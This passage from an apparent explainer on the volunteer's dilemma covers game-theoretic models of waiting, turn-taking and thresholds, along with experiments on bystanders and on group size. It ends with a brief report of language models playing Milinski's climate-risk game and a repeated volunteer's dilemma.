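The paper states that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but its figures for the second imply about $2.20. The last column therefore reflects a wider spread of generosity as well as a more lopsided one. Either way, the seven largest donors among 10,000 users can buy what would take fifteen donors among 100.

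This matters for Olson's argument that organising gets harder as a group grows. Olson thought social pressure and solidarity work best in small groups. Oliver and Marwell replied that the relevant group is the handful who might contribute, not everyone who would benefit. Seven donors out of 10,000 are easier to bring together than fifteen out of a hundred, provided the seven can find each other. If social ties were random, the five people in a city who would each give $1 million to a geology museum would probably never meet. In practice, very wealthy people tend to know one another, and the residents a new expressway would hurt most live along its route.

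As evidence, they cite a study of the American riots of the 1960s, in which the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of disorder. That fits their account, but it would also be expected if every resident had the same small chance of starting a disturbance. They put more weight on studies of social movements, which repeatedly found that a small number of very active people did most of the work.

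Oliver and Marwell agreed with Olson that thousands of people with equally small stakes will rarely act. Esteban and Ray quote an older version of the point from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it and the thousand will barely resist. The large group loses here because nobody in it has much at stake. If one of the thousand stood to lose 500 francs, that person would have a strong reason to resist.

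Oliver and Marwell's calculation left out the temptation for keen members to wait for one another. The private-cost model includes it and still largely supports their conclusion when the number of contributors needed stays fixed. People hold back more in larger groups, but not enough to cancel the advantage of having more members. When the number needed is a fixed share of the group, Olson's pessimism is right for large, unorganised groups, however much their members' costs vary.

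## Waiting for someone else, and taking turns

So far, each household has decided once whether to call, without knowing what the others were doing. On a real street, a household can wait a few minutes, find that nobody has called, and decide again. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, treats this as a different game, in which people can observe each other, choose how long to wait, and are harmed by the delay.

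Suppose each minute without power costs a household d = 1, a call costs c = 10, and everyone learns immediately when somebody calls. A household would then put up with up to ten minutes of darkness to avoid making the call. The crew needs the same amount of time whoever calls, so we can ignore that time.

This is a *war of attrition*, a model biologists devised for animals that compete for a prize until one gives up. On the street, the person who gives up makes the call, and the prize is not having to make it. In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) gives the example of penguins that stand around until one jumps into the water and the rest can see whether there are sharks.

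### How long identical households wait

In the symmetric equilibrium, each household calls at some constant rate λ per minute. Consider a household that thinks of waiting for one more short moment, of length dt:

- Waiting costs it d × dt.
- The chance that one of the n − 1 others calls in that moment is (n − 1) × λ × dt, which would save it c.

The household is indifferent between calling now and waiting if these are equal:

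d = (n − 1) × λ × c

λ = d/((n − 1)c)

All n households together call at a rate of nλ, so the expected delay is 1/(nλ), or (n − 1)c/(nd). With c = 10 and d = 1:

| Households (n) | Rate of calling per household, per minute | Expected delay in minutes | Average loss from calling | Still dark after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 9 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 4.8% |

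Somebody always calls eventually. In the one-round game, households get no second chance to call if nobody does. Here, a household that has waited half an hour faces the same choice as at the start, and calling is still better than staying in the dark for good. Two households almost never call at the same instant, so calls are not duplicated and all the waste comes from delay.

Each household loses 10 on average whatever the size of the group, the same as if it called immediately. In a pair, half of this loss comes from time spent in the dark and half from the even chance of being the one who calls. With a hundred households, nearly all of it comes from time spent in the dark. Being able to wait replaces the risk that nobody calls, as in the volunteer's dilemma, with a delay before someone does.

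People who tend to put things off wait longer still. Shi (2025) models two potential volunteers who must do the work before they get the benefit, like someone planning a trip for a group of friends. When both randomise, the expected delay grows if either favours the present more strongly.

### When everyone knows the costs

The waiting game also has equilibria in which one household calls immediately and the rest never do. As in the one-round game, any household can be the caller, so the option to wait does not by itself determine who calls.

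As in the one-round game, unequal costs lead to the odd result that the player with the higher cost is more likely to volunteer. Suppose a call costs one household 5 and its neighbour 10. For both to be indifferent between calling and waiting, the first must call at a rate of 0.1 per minute and the neighbour at 0.2, so the neighbour makes the call two times out of three. Levin finds this strange and suspects that, more realistically, the player with less to gain from holding out would give in immediately.

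Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, reach that outcome by giving the game an end. Suppose the company's hourly check will find the fault after 60 minutes anyway. The argument then runs backwards:

1. After minute 50, a call that costs 10 saves less than 10 minutes of darkness, so the higher-cost household won't make it. The lower-cost household is still willing until minute 55.
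2. If nobody has called by minute 50, the lower-cost household knows that it is on its own, so it calls then.
3. From minute 40 onwards, the neighbour would therefore rather wait for that call than pay 10.
4. The lower-cost household can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold out beyond minute 40. By the same reasoning it has no reason to hold out beyond minute 30, and so on back to the start.

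The household that finds calling less burdensome calls immediately. By the same reasoning, if people are otherwise alike, the volunteer is the person who gains most from the service, is most impatient for it, or will enjoy it longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski infer that professors close to retirement are less likely than younger colleagues to volunteer as head of department. Preferences about how the job is done make no difference as long as each person would still rather have anyone else do it than do it themselves.

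They also argue that this outcome stands out when the game has no fixed end, because it is the solution for every finite length. Under this argument, even a small difference in cost, such as 9.9 against 10, is enough to decide who calls, but only if both households know the figures and trust each other to follow the whole chain of reasoning. If the costs are exactly equal, the argument doesn't determine who calls.

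Levin describes a less demanding route, which needs only a little doubt about whether the other player will ever give in. Suppose each household thinks there is a 1% chance that its neighbour will never call. As the silence continues, each becomes more convinced that the other never will, and in equilibrium both must become certain at the same moment. The higher-cost household calls at twice the rate, so its silence is stronger evidence that it will never call. For both to become certain together, the lower-cost household must call at the very start with a probability of 90%. If the initial doubt is 0.1% instead of 1%, that probability rises to 97%.

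### When the costs are hidden

If households know only their own costs, waiting can reveal whose cost is lowest. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed a group whose members value the good equally but have different, private costs of providing it. According to Bilodeau and Slivinski's summary, there is an equilibrium in which people with higher costs wait longer, so the member with the lowest cost volunteers first.

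Nobody needs to randomise. A household with cost c holds out for a time T(c), and Levin's rule for how fast this time rises with cost is, in the street's terms,

T′(c) = (n − 1) × c × h(c)/d

where h(c) is the density of households with a cost just above c, among those whose cost is not below it. The rule again balances the loss from waiting slightly longer against the chance that one of the n − 1 others calls first.

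It follows that the expected delay is (n − 1)/(nd) times the expected lowest cost in the group. This is the formula for identical households with the lowest cost in place of the common one. If every cost from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the average cost is still 10, but the results are very different:

| Households (n) | Expected delay if all costs are 10 | Expected delay if costs range from 0 to 20 | Average loss per household if costs range from 0 to 20 |
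|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 0.2 |

Each household is willing to wait longer in a larger group. A household with a cost of 5 would hold out for 45 seconds in a pair, almost seven minutes among ten households, and an hour and a quarter among a hundred. It rarely has to wait that long, because the households with costs close to zero, which raised a large group's chance of success in the one-round game, give in almost immediately here, so larger groups are clearly better off.

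The result assumes that households with the same cost behave alike. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that even with private information there is generally a continuum of other equilibria, in which households with the same cost behave differently. For example, if one household has a reputation for never calling, its neighbour may call sooner, even when calling costs the neighbour more.

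### Helpers who arrive one at a time

A driver who comes upon a stranded traveller has to decide whether to stop without waiting to see what others do. In *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, Bergstrom (2017) studies people who come upon someone in trouble one after another and each decide once whether to help. In an interview about the paper, the American Economic Association's *Should I be a Good Samaritan?* (2017), Bergstrom imagines a driver for whom stopping would take an hour. Most people would stop on a road where the next car may be several hours away, but they might not on a busy road.

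Suppose that every driver is willing to stop only if this saves the traveller at least 30 minutes on average. With one car an hour, everybody stops, and the traveller waits an hour on average. With one car a minute, drivers can't all stop in equilibrium, because a driver who passed by would then delay the traveller by only a minute. They can't all drive past either. Instead, one driver in 30 stops, which makes the expected wait 30 minutes and leaves each driver indifferent between stopping and driving on. If traffic increases tenfold, each driver becomes a tenth as likely to stop, and the expected wait stays at 30 minutes.

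Bergstrom's other result is that the wait gets shorter when drivers differ. In the right-hand columns below, the number of minutes that a driver would have to save the traveller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60:

| Cars per hour | Drivers alike: share who stop | Drivers alike: expected wait | Drivers differ: share who stop | Drivers differ: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60 minutes | 100% | 60 minutes |
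| 2 | 100% | 30 minutes | 71% | 42 minutes |
| 60 | 3.3% | 30 minutes | 13% | 7.7 minutes |
| 600 | 0.3% | 30 minutes | 4% | 2.4 minutes |

The traveller on the busy road gets help sooner, even though far more people drive past without stopping. A low rate of helping per person is therefore poor evidence that help is hard to get in a crowded place.

With identical drivers, the wait is constant, whereas the delay on the street rose from five minutes to nine. It rose because each household expects the others to take ten minutes on average, however many there are, but may also make the call itself. This extra potential caller halves the delay in a pair but hardly changes it among a hundred. There is no such effect on the road, because a driver who has gone past can no longer help.

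### When several people must act

Many joint efforts build up gradually. Countries took an average of 810 days to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and more than two years passed before half of them had done so. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) cites this example and models the process as a series of rounds. In each round, anyone who hasn't yet contributed may do so at a private cost, but can't withdraw later. The game ends when the number of contributors reaches k.

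If k = 1, the results resemble those of Bliss and Nalebuff. The highest cost at which people volunteer rises each round towards v, so the group gets the good as long as at least one member's cost is below v. The delay vanishes as the group grows. If k is above one, the process can stop permanently, even when enough members would be willing to contribute.

Suppose two households must both call, the repair is worth 0.5 to each, each household's cost of calling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the loss from delay is negligible. If they had to decide at the same moment, neither would ever call. Each would call only if its cost were below some cut-off, and because costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that the other household calls equals that cut-off. A call would then be worth half the cut-off. The cut-off must also equal what a call is worth, so it can only be zero.

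Now suppose the households can wait and watch each other. Once one has called, the other will follow if its own cost is below 0.5. At the start, going first is worth 0.25, and households with low costs do it. But the longer a household stays silent, the higher its cost is likely to be. If both households know from the silence that the other's cost is above x, the chance that the other would follow is only (0.5 − x)/(1 − x). A household with a cost of x goes first only if half of this chance is at least x, which stops being true above about 0.19. Both households have costs below 0.5 in 25% of pairs. The repair happens in 15% of pairs, and in the remaining 10% both would have called if they had been sure of each other, but neither goes first.

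Time therefore helps this pair, which would otherwise have achieved nothing, but it does not help enough. Battaglini and Palfrey say the stoppages occur because people cannot tell whether others who hold back are procrastinating or are unwilling to contribute at all. With every round in which nobody contributes, those who have not yet contributed grow more pessimistic about each other's costs, although each new contributor brings the threshold closer.

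This problem does not arise in Levin's example of a faculty meeting that nobody may leave until five people have volunteered for a committee. A household on the street can give up hope and go to bed, but everyone at the meeting keeps losing time until the fifth person volunteers. Everyone would rather serve than sit there forever, so the only question is who gives in. In equilibrium, each person decides in advance how long to hold out and sticks to that regardless of how many colleagues have already volunteered.

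In large groups, the gradual build-up disappears. If the threshold grows more slowly than n^(2/3), there is an equilibrium in which the group succeeds almost immediately. If it grows faster, everyone's expected payoff tends to zero in every equilibrium. Battaglini and Palfrey's one-round model has the same boundary, so unlimited time to watch and respond does not let a large group meet a threshold that grows faster than n^(2/3).

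The proof of failure matches any equilibrium of the game with many rounds to a one-step procedure with the same payoffs. In this procedure, members privately report their costs to an imaginary mediator, who tells each whether to contribute. Battaglini and Palfrey had already shown that even the best such procedure fails in large groups when the threshold grows too fast, because members must find it worthwhile to report honestly and to obey. Letting members watch one another over many rounds therefore cannot do better than the best mediated procedure. The theorem concerns groups without outside enforcement and describes the limit as n grows, so a protest or a treaty with a few dozen potential members can still build up slowly.

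### Taking turns

Neighbours who share a cable for years will face more than one power cut, so they can use the calendar to decide whose turn it is to call. With c = 0.2 and v = 1 again, taking turns gives each of ten households an average payoff of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the same as drawing lots would give.

A rota of this kind is a sequence of the single-caller equilibria of the one-round game, so it requires no threats and works even for households that care nothing about the next power cut.

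Patience matters once a household can expect a neighbour to cover for it. Suppose a neighbour will step in tonight, but the rota then collapses and everyone randomises at all later power cuts. Skipping a turn saves c now and costs c on average every time after that, while a household that keeps to the rota pays c now and then once every n power cuts. Let δ be the weight that a household gives to a loss at the next power cut relative to the same loss tonight. Keeping to the rota is worthwhile if

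1/(1 − δⁿ) ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

With two households, δ must be at least 0.62. With ten, just over 0.50 is enough, because each household's next turn is far away. The cost of a call doesn't affect these thresholds, since it multiplies both sides of the inequality.

A group could also have several members share the cost every time. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the volunteers split one fixed cost equally. Any number of volunteers is then efficient, but in a single round, the only equilibria in which nobody randomises have one volunteer. In the repeated game, the group can sustain any number if its members are patient enough and stop cooperating for good once someone defects. The patience required is zero for one volunteer, highest for two, and lower for each further volunteer. It also falls as the group gets larger.

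The required δ jumps between one volunteer and two because a second volunteer makes the first dispensable. It then falls as more people volunteer. Suppose that anyone who drops out must make all later calls alone. One of two volunteers saves half the cost by dropping out, and δ must be at least 0.5 to deter this. One of ten saves only a tenth of the cost and then bears ten times as much of it as before, so a δ of 0.1 is enough. Amir and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement is for everybody to volunteer every time, which is efficient, equal and easy to settle on. That makes sense for a repair bill, but a telephone call cannot be split, and a rota spreads the burden evenly over time while requiring less patience.

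Unequal costs make it harder to agree on a rota. If calling always costs one household 0.2 and its neighbour 0.4, strict alternation wastes an average of 0.1 per power cut, but the arrangement with the lowest total cost has the first household call every time. Both rules are equilibria, and each household can defend the one that suits it. The conflict disappears if the costs change at random and everyone can see them, because the household with the lower cost that night can call, and the burden evens out over the years.

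If the costs change but remain private, this no longer works, since each household can claim that its cost is high tonight. The neighbours can still follow a fixed rota, which doesn't depend on what anyone says. Suppose two households each draw a new cost between 0 and 1 at each power cut, with every value equally likely, and the repair is worth 1 to each. Each gets 0.75 on average from alternating and 0.625 from deciding separately. If the one with the lower cost always called, each would get 0.83. The rota achieves more than half of the possible gain but not all of it, because the household whose turn it is sometimes has the higher cost. The neighbours might do better by letting a household skip its turn in return for taking two later ones, which it would want to do only when its cost was very high.

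Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, had pairs of players face the dilemma repeatedly. When costs were equal, most pairs took turns. When chance decided which player had the lower cost, the lower-cost player volunteered more often, but pairs coordinated on this less perfectly than the theory predicted. When the same player always had the lower cost, behaviour varied widely between pairs, as one would expect when it is efficient for that player to always volunteer but doing so leaves the shares unequal. The results support turn-taking between two players with equal costs, but the experiment didn't test whether ten people could keep track of whose turn it is.

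## Experiments on group size and volunteering

When one contributor is enough and all the players are identical, the symmetric equilibrium predicts that in larger groups each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. Evidence for the first prediction does not establish the second. With c = 0.2, each household in a pair calls 80% of the time, and nobody calls on 4% of evenings. On a street of ten, each household could call almost two thirds less often, about 28% of the time, and the failure rate would still be 4%. The theory predicts that the individual rate falls further, to 16%, which makes failure more common than in a pair.

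Researchers can calculate the share of groups in which nobody volunteers by counting them, or they can estimate it as (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of individuals who volunteer and n is the group size. The estimate assumes that people decide independently, which is reasonable for strangers at separate computers but not for people who can see each other.

### Bystanders to emergencies

Much of the interest in the first prediction comes from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The press reported that almost forty neighbours watched and none called the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it* that this was wrong, as Manning, Levine and Collins re-examined the case in 2007 and found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. By then the story had inspired decades of research.

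In the best-known experiment, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk to each other over an intercom from separate rooms. One voice then appeared to have a seizure. Each group contained only one real participant, because the researchers had arranged all the other voices in advance. They varied how many other people the participant believed were listening, and recorded whether the participant went for help before the seizure ended:

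| Bystanders, including the participant | Participants who went for help | Implied chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The middle column strongly supports the first prediction. The last column, which applies 1 − (1 − p)^n to the observed rates, does not support the second. It is only an extrapolation, since no group had more than one real bystander, but it suggests that the victim was about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one.

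Groups did worse in another experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), who let smoke into a waiting room, so the people inside might themselves be in danger. Of those who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke, but when three strangers waited together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. If each person in a group had been as likely to report it as a person alone, regardless of what the others did, someone would have done so in 98% of groups. Their explanation was that each person saw the others looking calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. This can happen without any free-riding, and it is unlikely during a power cut, when every household can see that the lights are off.

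*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) analyses security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by calming the aggressor or comforting the victim, and usually several did. Somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. Crowd size was not randomly assigned, and a long, loud fight may attract both more onlookers and more help. Even so, the footage is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crowd usually leaves a victim without help.

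Economists have since studied emergencies as games with payoffs. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade (2021) let participants decide whether and when to help someone. Participants who were alone helped immediately. Those in larger groups helped later and were less likely to help at all, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. But contrary to the model, people in need got help sooner and more often when the group was larger. Bergstrom's model of drivers on a busy road predicts both results if drivers differ in how willing they are to stop.

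*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from modified dictator games, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipients were better off.

Small groups sometimes fail to produce a volunteer even when they have time to wait. Kopányi-Peuker summarises a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. A member invested in about 84% of groups. In two thirds of those groups, the investment came in the last moments, which fits a waiting game better than a quick decision to help.

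### The game played for money

In the emergency experiments, nobody knows exactly what helping costs or what it is worth to the helper. Franzen (1995) fixed both. In a questionnaire given to 203 people, the good was worth 100 to each member of a group and volunteering cost 50. Franzen then put the respondents into groups and paid them accordingly. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, reproduce the results, shown here beside the symmetric equilibrium for c = 0.5:

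| Group size | Volunteering predicted | Volunteering observed | Failure predicted | Failure implied by the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 51 | 1% | 20% | 49% | 0% |
| 101 | 1% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

Volunteering fell as groups grew from two to seven people, then stayed between 20% and 35% in larger groups, although the equilibrium rate drops almost to zero. Only about 25 people answered for each group size, so the variation in the lower rows may be due to chance, but chance does not explain the gap between the observed 35% and the equilibrium rate of 1%.

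People might volunteer too often simply because the game is new to them, so Goeree and colleagues gave participants 20 rounds to learn, in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individual volunteering rates fell steadily with group size, as predicted. The share of groups with no volunteer also fell, although it was predicted to rise. The volunteering rates in Healy and Pate's low-cost groups likewise imply fewer failures in groups of six than in pairs.

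Kopányi-Peuker extended the test to far larger groups. After an unrelated experiment, 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, connected online, learned that they would each decide once whether to volunteer. If anyone in their group volunteered, every member would get €10. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. Everyone knew the size of their group.

| Group size | Cost | Volunteering predicted | Volunteering observed | Success predicted | Groups that succeeded |
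|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 22 of 33 |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 13 of 32 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 0.6% | 23% | 20% | 1 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | 1 of 1 |

Even the first prediction does poorly here, because volunteering drops between groups of three and groups of fifteen but does not keep falling in larger groups. The second prediction fails, since many groups of three went without the money while every larger group got it. At the higher cost, this was partly luck. If each of 15 people volunteers 11% of the time, about 17% of groups should have no volunteer, so six successes in a row had only about a one in three chance. Luck does not explain the result for the largest groups, because at the observed rates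 a group of a hundred would almost always have a volunteer.

In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have supplied. Their payments still came to only about a tenth of the group's benefit, so members earned nearly 1.8 times the expected amount in the symmetric equilibrium. At the higher cost, the larger groups earned more than four times the equilibrium amount, because in equilibrium so many of those groups would end up with nothing.

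In the questionnaire that followed, most of those who held back said they had expected others to volunteer. Those who volunteered agreed more strongly that they wanted to be sure of earning something than that they wanted to make everybody better off. This fits Guha's players who fear the worst, though people may have rationalized their choices afterwards. Women volunteered more often than men, and economics students less often than others. People in Valencia also volunteered more than people in Amsterdam, but the larger share of economics students in Amsterdam accounts for most of that difference.

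Kopányi-Peuker warns that a single round may not fairly test an equilibrium that people might approach only through experience. With practice, a few members of a large group might settle into volunteering while the rest learned to rely on them. The experiment by Goeree and colleagues partly meets this objection because it ran for 20 rounds, but its groups had no more than 12 members.

### A job for one worker in three hundred

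Volunteering in these experiments means giving up money, but in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) asked volunteers to do extra work instead. They hired almost 2,800 people on an online labour market to rate comments, then offered them a second round in teams of up to 400. Every member of a team would get a bonus if at least one did the extra work. Team size made no difference to how many volunteered.

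Some workers in that study did not know their team's exact size. This had no effect on volunteering either, although in theory it should increase it, because a worker who may be in a small team has more reason to act.

In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) report on more than 2,000 workers in teams of 3, 30 or 300. Each team needed only one volunteer for the extra task, which was to rate another 30 comments, partly to identify hate speech. The bonus was €0.90 for each member. Between 51% and 55% volunteered in teams of every size. At these rates, about 10% of three-person teams would have no volunteer, while a team of 30 would almost always have at least one. In a team of 300, more than 150 people volunteered.

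About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. Fewer volunteered when the second round was unpaid, so they were not volunteering just because they enjoyed the work. More volunteered when their bonus depended only on their own work. The chance to free-ride therefore reduced volunteering, but the number of teammates they could free-ride on did not affect it.

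Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, contrary to the free-rider's argument, since their own work was then less likely to be needed. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer, if others were helping. The decision to volunteer may also have influenced the belief, because people who have decided to volunteer may assume that others are like them.

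In a further experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the second round served no purpose beyond the bonus, and volunteering then did depend on team size. The size effect in laboratory games may therefore arise partly because participants have nothing to think about except money and other people's choices. Reporting a power cut has an obvious purpose, which may be one reason why somebody nearly always calls.

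### Choices with mistakes

The standard theory assumes that a household never calls if waiting is even slightly better. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey developed in 1995, drops this assumption. Players are more likely to choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they do so less often as the difference in payoffs grows. As in a Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how others will behave, so they allow for each other's mistakes.

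Suppose each of the other households calls with probability p. With v = 1, the average gain from calling instead of waiting is

g = (1 − p)^(n−1) − c

In the commonest version of the theory, a household then calls with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/μ))

where μ measures the amount of noise. If μ = 0.1, a household picks an option that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.3 about 95% of the time. In equilibrium, the probability that comes out of this formula must be the same p that went into g. With almost no noise, the result is the ordinary symmetric equilibrium. With a great deal of noise, each household might as well toss a coin.

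For c = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the two theories compare as follows:

| Households (n) | Nobody calls, without noise | Chance that a given household calls, with noise | Nobody calls, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 71% | 8% |
| 5 | 13% | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% | 6% |
| 100 | 20% | 12% | less than 0.001% |

Noise makes failure more likely in the pair, because each household calls 71% of the time instead of the ideal 80%. It makes failure less likely in the large group, where an ideal player would hardly ever call. The theory with noise still predicts that individual rates fall with group size, as most experiments find, but it no longer predicts that larger groups fail more often, which those experiments contradict. Goeree and Holt prove that with any amount of noise, the chance of failure tends to zero as the group grows. If the noise is strong enough, the chance falls with every added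 member.

This happens because a household that calls needlessly loses only 0.2, whether the street has ten households or ten thousand, so the incentive to avoid a needless call doesn't grow with the number of neighbours. In the table, the chance of calling cannot fall below 12%, however many neighbours there are.

Suppose the floor is smaller, so that every household calls by mistake, or on a whim, at least 5% of the time. With n households, the chance that nobody calls is then at most 0.95^n, which is 60% for ten households, 8% for fifty and 0.6% for a hundred. On the street of ten, the floor changes nothing, since each household already calls 16% of the time in equilibrium. With 33 or more households, the equilibrium rate would be below 5%, so the floor sets the rate instead. Adding households can then no longer lower the individual rate, so each added household makes a call more likely.

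Goeree and Holt allow the noise to include moods, a sense of duty and other motives that an observer cannot see, so "mistake" is not always the right word for it. In the data, a person who calls because they feel generous that evening looks the same as one who misjudged what the neighbours would do.

### Mistakes or different kinds of people?

The 5% floor could arise because everybody is occasionally erratic or because one household in twenty always calls. Either way, a randomly chosen neighbour has a 5% chance of calling regardless of the others, so a single decision from each person cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

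Repeated decisions can distinguish noise from individual differences. If noise alone explained people's choices, those who faced the same situation would volunteer about equally often over many rounds. Goeree and colleagues found significant differences between individuals, and then estimated a model in which people have different propensities to volunteer. Both explanations are needed to account for their results, since a single noise parameter explains the decline in failures but not the differences between players.

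If people in large groups volunteer by mistake, fewer should do so when volunteering costs more. In Kopányi-Peuker's groups of 39 or more, 22% of people volunteered at a cost of €5. The logit formula, with its noise level set to match that figure, implies that only about 11% would volunteer at €8, but 20% did. There was only one group of each size at each cost, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that some people volunteer whatever others do, as long as the good is worth more than it costs. Players who fear the worst behave this way, as do some altruists.

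Differences between people don't always make large groups safer. Suppose some bystanders care about a victim and the others never help. Those who care value the victim getting help at 1, and helping has a cost of 0.2. If 95% of people care, a lone bystander helps 95% of the time, but a group of ten provides help only 83% of the time, because those who care rely on each other to act. If only 30% care, a lone bystander helps 30% of the time, but a group of ten still provides help 83% of the time. Those who care know they have fewer people to rely on, so each of them in the group helps 55% of the time, compared with 17% when 95% care.

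In a laboratory experiment and in data from earlier field experiments on bystanders, Campos-Mercade (2020) found that one person alone is more likely than a group to produce the good outcome when most people are willing to make a sacrifice to act morally, and less likely when most are not. This helps explain why studies have had conflicting results on whether victims do better with a crowd.

However, the presence of people who never help cannot explain why very large groups almost always succeed. In the example, the failure rate climbs back towards 20% as the group grows, because the caring bystanders still wait for one another. To succeed almost every time, a large group needs at least a few members who act without considering whether somebody else will.

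### A threshold with a risk attached

All of these experiments required only one volunteer. When a group needs several volunteers, it can also fail because its members do not trust each other to contribute. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game of this kind to model efforts to prevent dangerous climate change.

Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone then saw what the others had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. The threshold was a sum of money rather than a number of contributors, and an equal share of it was €20 per student, or €2 per round.

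Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, derive when an equilibrium that reaches the target exists. A player who has to give x euros in total for the group to succeed keeps 40 − x. A player who gives nothing, and so lets the group fail, keeps €40 with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of loss. Giving x is worthwhile only if

40 − x ≥ 40 × (1 − r), or x ≤ 40r

At a risk of 10%, nobody should give more than €4, and six players would raise no more than €24. At 50%, the limit is €20 each, which is just enough to reach the €120 target. At 90%, it is €36. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium at all three levels, because no player can reach the target alone.

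| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students responded to the stakes in the right direction. Missing the target is sensible when the risk is 10%, so the failures in the last row are not a problem. The problem is in the first row, where half of the groups missed a target that would have left their members five times better off than giving nothing, even though they had ten rounds in which to watch each other. A game with two stable outcomes can lead to such failures, whereas the large groups always found a single volunteer.

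Other evidence on thresholds is more limited. Murnighan, Kim and Metzger (1993) described hypothetical situations to students and found that more students offered to volunteer when the group needed more volunteers. In the best symmetric equilibrium for the street of ten, the probability of calling also rises steadily with the number of calls required. But the students earned nothing for their answers, and the effect of group size varied between situations.

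Croson and Marks (2000) combined the results of many threshold experiments that used real payments. They found that people contributed more when the *step return* was higher. The step return is the total value of the good to the group divided by the smallest total cost of providing it, or nv/(kc) in the terms used here. Adding members raises this ratio, but Nöldeke and Peña proved that adding members lowers contributions in the best symmetric equilibrium. The experiments that Croson and Marks reviewed had at most ten people in a group, so they don't show whether contributions in a group that needs six contributors would collapse at 23 members, as the model implies, or whether a larger group would find six contributors as easily as Kopányi-Peuker's large groups found one.

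### Language models as players

In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues had copies of five language models play Milinski's game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. The students had responded to the risk, but most of the models did not. All except Grok 4.20 gave about an equal share at every positive risk, and all except GPT-5.6 Luna gave as much even at zero risk, when giving could only lower their payoff. GPT-5.6 Luna gave clearly more at high risk than at low risk only when it was told that nothing but its own payoff mattered.

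*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models (OLMo-3, SmolLM2, Mistral/Zephyr, Llama/Tülu-3, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade) in a repeated three-player volunteer's dilemma. As the cost of volunteering rose from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit, volunteering fell from 81% to 70% in the base models and from 46% to 34% in the fully trained ones. Both declines are much smaller than in the one-round symmetric equilibrium, where the rate would fall from 65% to 6%.

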